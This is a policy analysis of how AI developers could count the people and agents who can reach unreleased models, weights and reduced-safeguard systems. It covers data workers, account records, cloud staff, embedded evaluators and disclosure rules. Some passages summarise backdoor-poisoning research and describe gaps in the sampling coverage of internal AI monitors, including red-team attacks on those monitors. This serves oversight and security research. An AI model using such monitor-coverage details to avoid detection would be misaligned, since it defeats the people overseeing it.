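- name its five largest sources of new human-generated data;
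- give the instructions it provides for producing that data;
- explain what the workers earn, where they are and what labour protections they have.

None of the three covers how many people do the work or what they can access, so a company could get full marks without giving a headcount.

The three indicators belong to a group of 34 about the resources that go into a model. The median company met six. Mistral and Midjourney met none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each. IBM's overall score of 95 equals the sum of the highest scores in the index's three groups, so it met all 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclosed little about how they built their models, but it isn't possible to tell from their totals which indicators they met.

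A company can pass some indicators by saying that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. If the scorers apply this rule to data labour, a developer that knows little about its data workers could pass by naming its vendor. Some companies may also pass because they have no such workers. Several reported for the 2024 index that they used no human labour to create training data.

The companies also differed in how much they cooperated. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team wrote the reports on Anthropic, xAI and four others from public information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that the lack of disclosure about data labour had persisted through both earlier editions and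 affected most or all developers, so it is not just a result of this method.

### What data workers can access

Data workers most commonly have access to task instructions. A guide for rating answers shows how the developer wants a model to behave, and it may also reveal a weakness the developer is trying to fix. A worker usually sees the guide for one project, but one who moves between projects can learn a good deal about a developer's priorities.

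Workers who compare an unreleased model's answers, or try to make it fail, can copy those answers but can't copy the model's weights through the endpoint. A rival could use the answers to judge the developer's progress or train an imitation. One person working by hand would be slow to collect enough answers for training, and the developer can limit the number of requests from each account.

Other projects involve real users' conversations. In August 2025 Business Insider reported that contractors reviewing conversations with Meta's AI had seen names, phone numbers and other personal details. A leak of this material would harm the users even if rivals learned nothing about the model from it. Developers can reduce the risk by removing identifying details first, although people often reveal who they are during a conversation.

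Data workers can also change the model through their work. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* describes annotators who recorded which answer was better and explained why, and subject experts who wrote rubrics (criteria for marking answers). A single rating among many thousands has little effect, but a rubric can affect far more of the training if software uses it to mark every answer on a subject.

Some evidence suggests that a small amount of bad data can cause harm. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a simple backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. But the researchers added the documents to pretraining data, and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. The experiment doesn't show that an annotator could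 plant something more dangerous, especially if other people check the work.

A vendor's own staff often have much broader access than its contractors. According to Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*, developers give vendors prompts for unreleased models, test sets, product plans and fine-tuning details. After Meta bought its stake in Scale, Google planned to cut ties because labelling vendors often see its private datasets and prototype products. OpenAI wound down its work with Scale too. Surge's 130 full-time employees may therefore matter more to the security of its customers' plans than most of its 50,000 contractors. An attack on a vendor can expose the same material to outsiders, as may have happened at Mercor in 2026.

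A vendor may also serve rival developers. In November 2026, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor wanted Chinese model developers as customers. Separate teams and confidentiality agreements can keep the projects apart, but they don't stop a worker from remembering one developer's instructions while working for another.

### Shared and rented accounts

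Vendors usually count workers by counting accounts, which is reliable only if each account has one user. Posada's research on Venezuelan data workers, published in 2022, describes households in which relatives helped with tasks and shared accounts. Press reports describe online groups where people sell or rent accounts that have passed a platform's checks, including to people in countries where the platform doesn't offer work. This evidence shows that people share, sell and rent accounts, but it can't show what proportion of accounts is affected.

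Suppose the invented company's data workers query its unreleased model through 500 accounts. The holders of 15 accounts each share theirs with one relative, and the holders of another ten have all rented theirs to one person and no longer log in. The accounts then have 506 users, so the vendor's total of 500 is only about 1 per cent too low, but its list omits 16 people who have access and includes ten who don't use it.

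A background check on the registered account holder does not cover a relative or renter who uses the account. If someone leaks an answer, the log may lead to the wrong person. The vendor may also close an account and then approve a new one that the same renter controls.

Vendors check on their workers in ways that can be intrusive. Mint reports that Mercor interviews applicants by video and requires those it hires to install time-tracking software. One purpose is to catch people who use AI to do the reviewing, and Mercor said it had caught some. A worker who does this may paste an unreleased model's answer into another company's chatbot, which gives that company a copy even if the worker never shares an account.

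An interview establishes who applied, but it can't show whether the same person is doing the work a month later. Repeated face checks would show this better, but they create a store of sensitive data that thieves can steal. After the Mercor breach, contractors filed at least seven class actions over exposed information that included biometric data and screenshots, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*.

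### Whether to count data workers as insiders

The simplest argument for counting data workers as insiders is that CISA's definition probably covers them already. Some can also use data-labelling accounts to influence training data, which members of the public can't do. A developer that excludes them because a vendor pays them may leave them out of its security training and give them no way to report problems.

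The argument against counting data workers as insiders is that most of them have narrow access for a short time. At the invented company, including them raises the number of current insiders from 1,165 to 3,165, although none of the 2,000 data workers can read the weights. A security team that divided its attention equally among all insiders would spend almost two-thirds of it on data workers. Intensive vetting would also be costly and hard to justify for someone who spends a few hours rating recipes.

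This objection is a good reason for lighter controls on most data workers, but not for leaving them out of every count. The 500 who can query the unreleased model belong in that endpoint's access perimeter, and all 2,000 belong in the perimeter of whatever instructions or datasets they see. People who write rubrics or can alter many examples deserve closer checks than people who rate a few answers, even if both groups have the same type of account.

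To apply this distinction, a developer needs more detailed figures from its vendor than the size of the vendor's network. It could ask how many people worked on its project each week, how many have worked on it in total, and how many of the vendor's own staff can see the complete dataset. Mercor should be able to supply the weekly figure, since it already tracks its contractors' time.

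## Counting access from account records, risk reports and audits

A vendor can tell a developer how many people worked on a project, but the developer needs its own account records to see what those people could access. The records show which logins exist, which groups they belong to and what each group is allowed to open. Engineers set up these records to grant access, so counting people from them takes some work.

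### From permissions to people

Suppose the invented company wants to know how many people can read the weights of its unreleased model. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the asset and a date. The asset includes every copy of the weights, such as backups and checkpoints (versions saved during training), because an old copy may have looser permissions than the main one.
2. List every account and group with permission to open the storage that holds those copies.
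3. Expand the groups. One group often contains another, so permission for the engineers who run the model may extend to an on-call team that somebody added two years ago.
4. Add the accounts that have no permission now but could get it, either by making a request or because they belong to administrators who can grant it.
5. Match the accounts to people. Accounts that belong to software go on a separate list, and a shared account counts once for each of its users.
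6. Remove duplicates, since one person may have both an ordinary account and an administrator's account.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Permissions on the storage | 6 accounts and 2 groups |
| After expanding the groups | 21 accounts |
| After adding 18 accounts that can request access and 5 that can grant it | 44 accounts |
| After setting aside 4 software accounts and splitting one account that three people share | 42 entries |
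| After removing 7 duplicates | 35 people |

The final 35 are the people who can read the weights in the earlier examples. The storage settings show only eight lines, so a manager who looked at nothing else might assume that about eight people had access. The 45 data-centre workers who can touch the servers don't appear in any of these records, so the company would have to get their names from the data centre's badge system.

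Of the 35 people, 14 have standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. Another 17 can request temporary access, which expires after a few hours or days, and the last four are administrators who could grant themselves access. According to usage logs, only 11 people opened the files in the past month. Depending on the definition, the company could truthfully report that 11, 14, 35 or 80 people have access to the weights.

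If the company followed RAND's advice that nobody should have permanent access, the 14 people with standing access would have to request it each time. The number with standing access would fall from 14 to zero, but the same 35 people could still get at the weights. The change would still be worthwhile, because each request leaves a record and may need a second person's approval. In the earlier risk formula, the number of people would stay the same, but an attempted theft would be less likely to succeed.

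The number of people who have used their access is nearly always smaller than the number who could get access, because many permissions exist for emergencies or for work that has ended. Comparing the two helps a company find permissions to remove. At the invented company, 24 people could access the weights but haven't in a month, and some of them probably don't need to. But an insider who plans a theft may open the files only once, so an estimate of risk should count everyone who could get access.

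Logs can also be incomplete. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page document from the company, mentions an employee whose use of AI left no log, even though it involved a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic also runs automated monitors on samples of its internal traffic. One covers 25 per cent of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. Someone who made 100 requests of the second kind would have about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in that monitor's sample. The monitor is meant to find misbehaviour, and Anthropic couldn't use it to count users.

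### People who are on no list

Account records miss people who share a login and people who use a model through a vendor's platform that appears to the developer as a single account. A second list can help estimate how many people the records miss.

Suppose another invented developer wants to count the vendor workers who can query its unreleased model. Its account system lists 900 people, its vendors' records list 600, and 450 people appear on both. The combined list has 900 + 600 − 450 = 1,050 people.

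To estimate how many people are on neither list, the developer can use capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If three-quarters of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about three-quarters of the population. Here, 450 of the 600 people in the vendors' records, or 75 per cent, are also in the account system. If the account system lists 75 per cent of everyone with access, the total is:

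900 × 600 / 450 = 1,200

That leaves 150 people with access who are on neither list. The estimate of 1,200 has a margin of error of about 40 in either direction, at 95 per cent confidence, but that margin covers only chance and makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other.

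Real lists seldom meet this condition. A developer often creates accounts from the names its vendor sends, so people in the vendor's records are more likely than others to be in the account system. This makes the overlap too large, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too small.

For example, suppose the account system lists 75 per cent of the people in the vendors' records but only 50 per cent of everyone else. The 450 people who appear only in the account system are then half of the 900 people missing from the vendors' records, so the true total is 600 + 900 = 1,500. That leaves 450 people on neither list, three times the original estimate.

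Other mistakes make the estimate too high. One list may have "A. Kumar" where the other has "Anil Kumar", and if the developer missed 50 such matches, the estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,350. The estimate would also be too high if the developer left its own employees in the account list, because they would not appear in the vendors' records.

A third list from a separate source, such as a record of the devices that connect to the model, would help show how much the first two depend on each other. Even a good estimate doesn't give the developer names, so it can't be used to close specific accounts. It is mainly a warning that the list is incomplete. It is least reliable for people who deliberately stay off every list, such as someone who rents another worker's account.

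### Reporting counts by level of access

Delaney and colleagues propose approximate counts of the employees and contractors at each level of access. The developer would also have to state the rules for who qualifies for each level. The proposal also covers retired models that are still highly capable, whose weights a company might guard less carefully once it has stopped using them.

The developer would also report how many people can use model versions with reduced safety filters, such as helpful-only models. A count based only on access to weights would miss people who can only type requests into a helpful-only model. They have little chance of stealing it, but could ask it for help with a weapon.

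Developers would need to report only on their highest-risk internal model, and would update the access counts every quarter even if little else had changed. One candidate is Anthropic's Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and the company does not plan to release it. Everyone who uses an unreleased model like this is either on the developer's staff or an outsider the developer has given access.

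The proposal doesn't specify whether "contractors" include a vendor's data workers or a cloud provider's technicians, or whether someone who could request access counts as having it. The invented company could therefore put 14, 35 or 80 in the row for weights. Regulators would need to settle these questions before they could compare two developers, or even one developer's figures from one quarter to the next.

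Delaney and colleagues' reason for a confidential annex is that published details could help a malicious insider. This is persuasive for details of a developer's monitoring and access rules. For example, a foreign intelligence service that knew which job titles carry access to the weights would know whom to approach. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into their systems).

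The argument is weaker for the headcounts. A thief who knew that "between 20 and 50" people can reach the weights would still not know who they are or how to get past the controls. A very small number might be sensitive, since a recruiter could infer that the group is worth identifying one by one, but publishing a range such as "fewer than 50" would remove most of that risk.

Publication also has benefits that a confidential annex can't provide. Delaney and colleagues accept that the value of reporting depends on whether the regulator has the staff to check what it receives, and it may not. Other developers can also learn from what one company publishes. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the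 earliest of Anthropic's own incidents had gone undetected for roughly three months. Those incidents concerned model behaviour, but a company could also learn from a rival that it had forgotten to count a group of people.

A reasonable compromise is to publish rounded counts, with the asset, the date and the method, and to give regulators the exact figures and the access rules. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar split for data on how well a developer's controls work, in which the public would get aggregate or redacted indicators and a designated auditor would see the full data in confidence.

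### What developers have published

The largest access count that a developer has published is in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers were by mistake not running on the platforms where vendors' workers rate and write material for its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report put the number of people with this unfiltered access at roughly 50,000.

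That is more than nine times the 5,300 people Anthropic employed on 30 September 2026. The 50,000 made about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. The 50,000 is probably a total for the whole 11 months. If so, fewer people had access at any one time. The total also doesn't show how many of them could query an unreleased model. Some may have been able to use only publicly available models, though without this safeguard.

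The 50,000 people belong in the broader group that Delaney and colleagues want developers to count, people with access to versions that have reduced safety filters. The missing classifiers didn't make these systems helpful-only models, because a model can still refuse a request as a result of its training.

The incomplete count in this case also distorted a risk estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic published its first risk report, which rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as very low. The company now admits that it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk, and it has changed the February rating to low. Calculations from the account records could not have caught the error, because Anthropic made it when choosing which systems to examine. A later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

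Anthropic had not vetted these workers itself, and it said that many of its vendors could not have screened out even attackers in the lower of its two categories of chemical and biological threat. Elsewhere, Anthropic has described manually vetting users, including their organisation's legitimacy and security practices, before giving them models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. So it had a vetting process for people with this kind of access but did not know that it needed to apply that process to the vendors' workers.

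Anthropic has published much more about its controls on model weights than about how many people they apply to. In 2025, it listed limits on how fast data can leave its systems, control over the software on staff computers, and two-person authorisation. By ai.rud.is's count, the August 2026 report includes ten controls, among them hardware security keys and a rule that users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. This rule limits what a thief can do with a stolen session, but it doesn't reduce the number of people entitled to log in.

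The August report has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and doesn't reveal which six controls they apply to. The company still excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security is meant to stop, so the exemption that Habryka and Karnofsky argued over remains, although the policy that contained it is no longer in force. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web gives the number of people the exemption covers.

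The table sets these disclosures beside the access rules in other developers' 2025 frameworks. Some of those rules may have changed since.

| Developer | Control on access | People who can query an unreleased model | People who can reach the weights | People with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | Two-person authorisation for weights, hourly logins | – | – | about 50,000 vendor workers, May 2025 to April 2026 |
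| OpenAI | Access by job function and need | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Security based on RAND's levels | – | – | – |
| Meta | A core research team for high-risk models, a small number of experts for critical ones | – | – | – |
| xAI | Aims to stop theft by non-state actors | – | – | – |

A dash marks an unknown number. The company may still have published one, for example in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failures. The one filled cell is therefore a poor reason to think Anthropic's access is looser than other developers', because they may have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed.

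Redactions make it harder to tell what an omission means. Anthropic removes text from its public reports if it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The company asks internal and external reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. For the August report, it also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the draft, though a model is not an independent reviewer of its developer. According to The Next Web, one criticism in the review was that Anthropic had removed an entire incident when it could have published an abstracted version, and Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

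### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have almost the same text on internal use. According to Delaney and colleagues, both require a developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also report on the catastrophic risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

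Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. The developer writes its own plan and may redact the published version where necessary. It could comply with a plan that limits access to "authorised personnel" without disclosing how many people that includes.

The EU's code of practice requires more detail, but only from companies that sign it. They must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including for developing, overseeing or testing other models, and must describe all their security measures. The AI Act applies whether or not a company has signed the code, but it doesn't make clear whether its duties cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

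None of these provisions requires a count of people at each level of access. But a signatory to the EU code would find it hard to do without one, because it must list everyone who might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights before it can run the background checks the code calls for. That list would have to include people who could request access, so it should resemble the list produced by the fourth step of the counting procedure. The company should therefore already have the total if a regulator asks for it.

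Incident-reporting deadlines are another reason to keep the list up to date. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer without a current list might use up much of that time working out who could have caused the incident.

### What an outside auditor could check

One way an auditor with access to the developer's records could test its count is to sample accounts. Suppose the developer lists 1,400 accounts that can query its unreleased model. The auditor picks 60 at random and asks who uses each one, who approved it and whether the user still needs it. If all 60 pass, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the accounts are faulty, which could still mean up to 70 accounts. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the auditor would have to check about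 300 accounts and find no faults.

This test can't find people who are missing from the list, so in the other test the auditor takes names from vendors' payment records, badge logs and lists of recent leavers, then checks what each person can reach. Trying recent leavers' logins would also turn up any that still work. If the developer's list includes everyone in the sample who has access and no one who lacks it, the auditor can be more confident that the list is complete.

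Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors the access this work requires, including non-public records and interviews with staff. Their audits would cover information security and the internal use of models. For the most sensitive records, part of the audit team could work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, while outsiders would get a summary. An auditor could therefore publicly confirm that a developer's count is sound without revealing it.

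The confirmation is less reliable the more the auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out serious deception only at the fourth, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor today could probably find an account that a developer had overlooked, but could not rule out that the developer was hiding a copy of the weights.

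Some outside review already takes place. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Someone from METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is. These reviews show that outsiders can see confidential material and still criticise the company in public, but none of them audited who has access to its systems.

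Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request an external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not yet requested a review.

An auditor should also ask who is responsible for the access rules. Carlucci and colleagues built a model of a generic AI developer from public frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found that these documents describe many of the controls that enforce access rules, but don't identify who writes the rules or keeps them current. Companies may well have someone doing this job and not disclose it. But if nobody does it, exceptions can accumulate. For example, a researcher might get temporary permission for an urgent experiment, and nobody cancels it. A year later, dozens of similar permissions could still be open, though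 each may have been reasonable when it was approved.

For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the number and age of exceptions. This usefully supplements a headcount, because a total that stays at 35 for a year could include 35 people who need access, or 20 who need it and 15 whose exceptions nobody has reviewed. So far, the evidence that exceptions build up at AI developers is only theoretical, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from any company.

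An audited count also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, with new reviews after events such as a model release or a serious incident. Hiring a new labelling vendor or moving the weights to another cloud provider should also trigger a new review of the count, because either could give hundreds more people access in a week.

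## Cloud staff, outside evaluators and AI agents

A developer can check every account on its own systems and still miss the cloud staff who run its rented servers. Outside evaluators are easier to find because most of them need a login, but they work for someone else. AI agents often use an employee's login, so the records may show only the employee.

### What staff at a cloud provider can do

A technician who replaces failed disks in a data centre has physical access to the servers and can remove a disk or attach a device, even without a login. An engineer who maintains the software that divides servers between customers has administrative access and may be able to copy a customer's disk or memory remotely. Contractual access is permission, with or without the means to use it. For example, a provider that sells a developer's model to its own customers has a right to store the weights, and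 a support agreement may let the provider's engineers access the developer's systems after a fault.

| Access | What it allows | Who vets the people | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Touching, removing or tampering with machines | The data centre's operator, or its contractors | The operator, from badge records |
| Administrative | Changing or copying systems remotely | The cloud provider | The provider, from its account records |
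| Contractual | Whatever the agreement permits | Usually left to the company that signed | Nobody, unless the contract requires a list |

Someone can have permission to copy weights or the means to copy them without having both. The dispute over Anthropic's exemption for insiders was partly about the difference between the two.

The invented company got the names of its 45 data-centre workers from a badge system. If it rents its servers, its total of 80 people leaves out the provider's remote administrators, because they never enter the building and their logins belong to the provider. Twenty such administrators would raise the total to 100. The company would have to ask the provider how many there are, and could require an answer in the contract.

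Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers services that log certain kinds of access by the provider's staff, or require the customer's approval first. These logs help a developer investigate suspicious access, but the developer can't use them to count the staff who are able to get in, since most of those people may never have needed to.

### Encryption while a model is running

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and as they move between machines. But a server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator who controls the server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment.

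The developer keeps the decryption key on a system that the provider doesn't control. When the server starts, its processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The developer's key service sends the decryption key into the protected area only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the version the developer approved. An administrator who alters the software to copy the weights therefore doesn't receive the key, and copying the protected memory yields only encrypted data. Large models run mostly on specialised chips such as graphics processors, so the protection must also cover those chips and the links between them.

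The administrator can still switch the server off, delete the encrypted files, or see when requests arrive and how large they are. Secrets can also leak through timing, power use and similar clues, which security researchers call side channels. The RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists side-channel attacks among the risks of access to computing infrastructure, and describes this kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke.

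Physical access is a particular weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers by reading the traffic to their memory. The attacker needed both physical access and administrator rights, so a technician and an administrator might succeed together even if neither could alone.

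If the invented company adopted confidential computing, the 45 data-centre workers would stay in the access perimeter, but their attempts at theft would succeed less often. If the success rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent, the group's expected thefts would fall from 0.0045 to 0.00045 a year. The company would also have to count anyone on its own staff who can approve new software or change the rules for releasing the key. Such a person could approve software that copies out the weights, even without permission to open the files.

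### Levels of access for evaluators

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access for the outsiders who test models. The levels combine what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they get:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access and limited information. They can also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem.
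- **AL2** adds the ability to fine-tune the model on their own data and to see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word or fragment of a word in its answer.
- **AL3** adds the model's internal calculations and much fuller information, including the developer's rules on which employees can access its systems.

An evaluator checking a developer's access count would therefore need at least some of the information in AL3. The levels measure how closely evaluators can inspect a model and are a poor guide to how much harm an evaluator could do with it. AL1 already includes helpful-only models and the ability to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which is all a malicious evaluator would need to get help with a cyberattack.

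Deeper access creates other risks. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry what they learn at one developer to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage these risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers already. Secure enclaves could help with AL3, but existing tools are cumbersome and not efficient enough for very large models.

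Hurel and colleagues use the same three labels, but their AL3 explicitly includes access to the weights. Under the January paper's definition, an evaluator at AL3 could study the model's internal calculations through an interface without being able to download the model. Two developers could therefore each report ten evaluators at AL3 when all ten at one company can copy the weights and none at the other can. A developer reporting such a count needs to state whether the weights can leave its servers.

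### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The RUSI report, which Google funded, draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including people from AI developers and evaluators. Its matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. The table below shows five of the eight risks. "Safety bypass" means getting around a model's safeguards, and "access persistence" means exploiting access that should have ended.

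| Type of access | Model theft | Changing the model | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading its internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing its internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
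| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Connected tools and software | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A dash means the matrix gives no rating. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without this access, and "low" means the access contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is, so a developer can't use them as the success rates in the earlier risk formula. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want them refined with data from real evaluations.

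They conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, because it could let an attacker tamper directly with the model's behaviour. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least, though evaluation results still rate "high" for accidental exposure. A headcount limited to people who can copy the weights would leave out many evaluators whose notes could show an attacker where a model's safeguards fail.

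The report makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for vetting third parties and screening their personnel. A shared duty is easy to neglect, so the contract should name who will do each check. The developer can count the evaluators' accounts, but only the evaluators' employer knows which colleagues have read their notes.

*How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes how METR limits that wider group by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. METR does this partly to reduce its own insider risk.

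### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluators were to have employee-level access.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto publication, and METR can say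 publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

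Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that independence means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially. These conditions help the public judge whether to trust an evaluator, but they don't include a background check, so an evaluator could meet all four and still be vulnerable to blackmail.

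In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, and the protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests. METR will run two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Its staff will therefore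 do work that an ordinary contractor might do, but Goodfire will also publish findings.

OpenAI gives assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among them. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues it falls short of Altman's pledge. The wording supports him, because an employee's access doesn't normally end with one assigned study. But narrower access is easier to secure, and OpenAI may extend it after the pilots.

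### Whether the oversight is worth the extra access

Six outside assessors would equal about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. If each of OpenAI's four partners sent six, the 24 assessors would equal about 0.5 per cent of OpenAI's workforce, which press reports in March put at roughly 4,500. Their share of exposure over time is even smaller when visits are short. For example, Apollo's six people working for four months amount to two person-years.

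The added risk depends mostly on what the evaluators can do. Suppose the invented company let six evaluators read the weights. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, as assumed earlier, they would add 0.003 to the 0.0234 thefts expected each year, an increase of about 13 per cent. If they could only query the model, they would add a negligible 0.000006.

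The evaluators could reduce the risk of theft as well as add to it. If they could read the weights, their recommendations would have to cut the number of thefts expected from everyone else by about 13 per cent to offset the risk they add. This could be possible if a security weakness affects many accounts. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that a few outsiders can find faults the company has missed, though it doesn't show how much fixing those faults lowered the risk. The evaluators' main purpose is to assess whether the models themselves are dangerous, which is broader than preventing theft.

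Leaks of know-how are harder to limit. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies, and METR is assessing OpenAI too. Clubic reports that, to reduce this risk, the METR team at Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Withholding the architecture has a drawback, because information that a developer considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters in a report carried by NDTV.

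The case for embedded evaluators is strong when teams are small, have fixed end dates and cannot copy the weights. It would be weaker for a large, permanent programme whose members moved between rival developers. Developers also choose their own evaluators, so a company could keep its access perimeter small by inviting only organisations that ask to see little.

### What counts as one AI agent

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. That is nearly six for every employee. But this is a count of running copies, so it can't be added to the number of people with logins or compared directly with a count of non-human identities.

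An agent is a model connected to tools and given a task. Many copies of the same model can run at once, and several can share one account. Suppose the invented company uses agents as follows:

| Arrangement | Accounts created for agents | Copies running at once | Models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 engineers each run ten agents under their own logins | 0 | 2,000 | Model A |
| A testing system runs 500 agents under one shared account | 1 | 500 | Model A |
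| 40 agents have an account each | 40 | 40 | Model B |
| Total | 41 | 2,540 | 2 |

The company could report 41, 2,540 or two, depending on what it counts. Accounts are the best unit for finding out what agents can access, because permissions belong to accounts and an administrator can cancel them. But a list of the 41 accounts leaves out the 2,000 agents that use engineers' logins. If one of those agents copied a file, the log might show that the engineer had done it. Marking each session as human or automated would solve this without giving every agent an account.

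The number of running copies is more useful for estimating how much activity the company has to monitor. It changes constantly, because an agent may finish its task in minutes. If 30,000 agents were always running and each took two hours, the platform would complete 360,000 runs a day. A fault that appeared in one run in a million would occur about once every three days.

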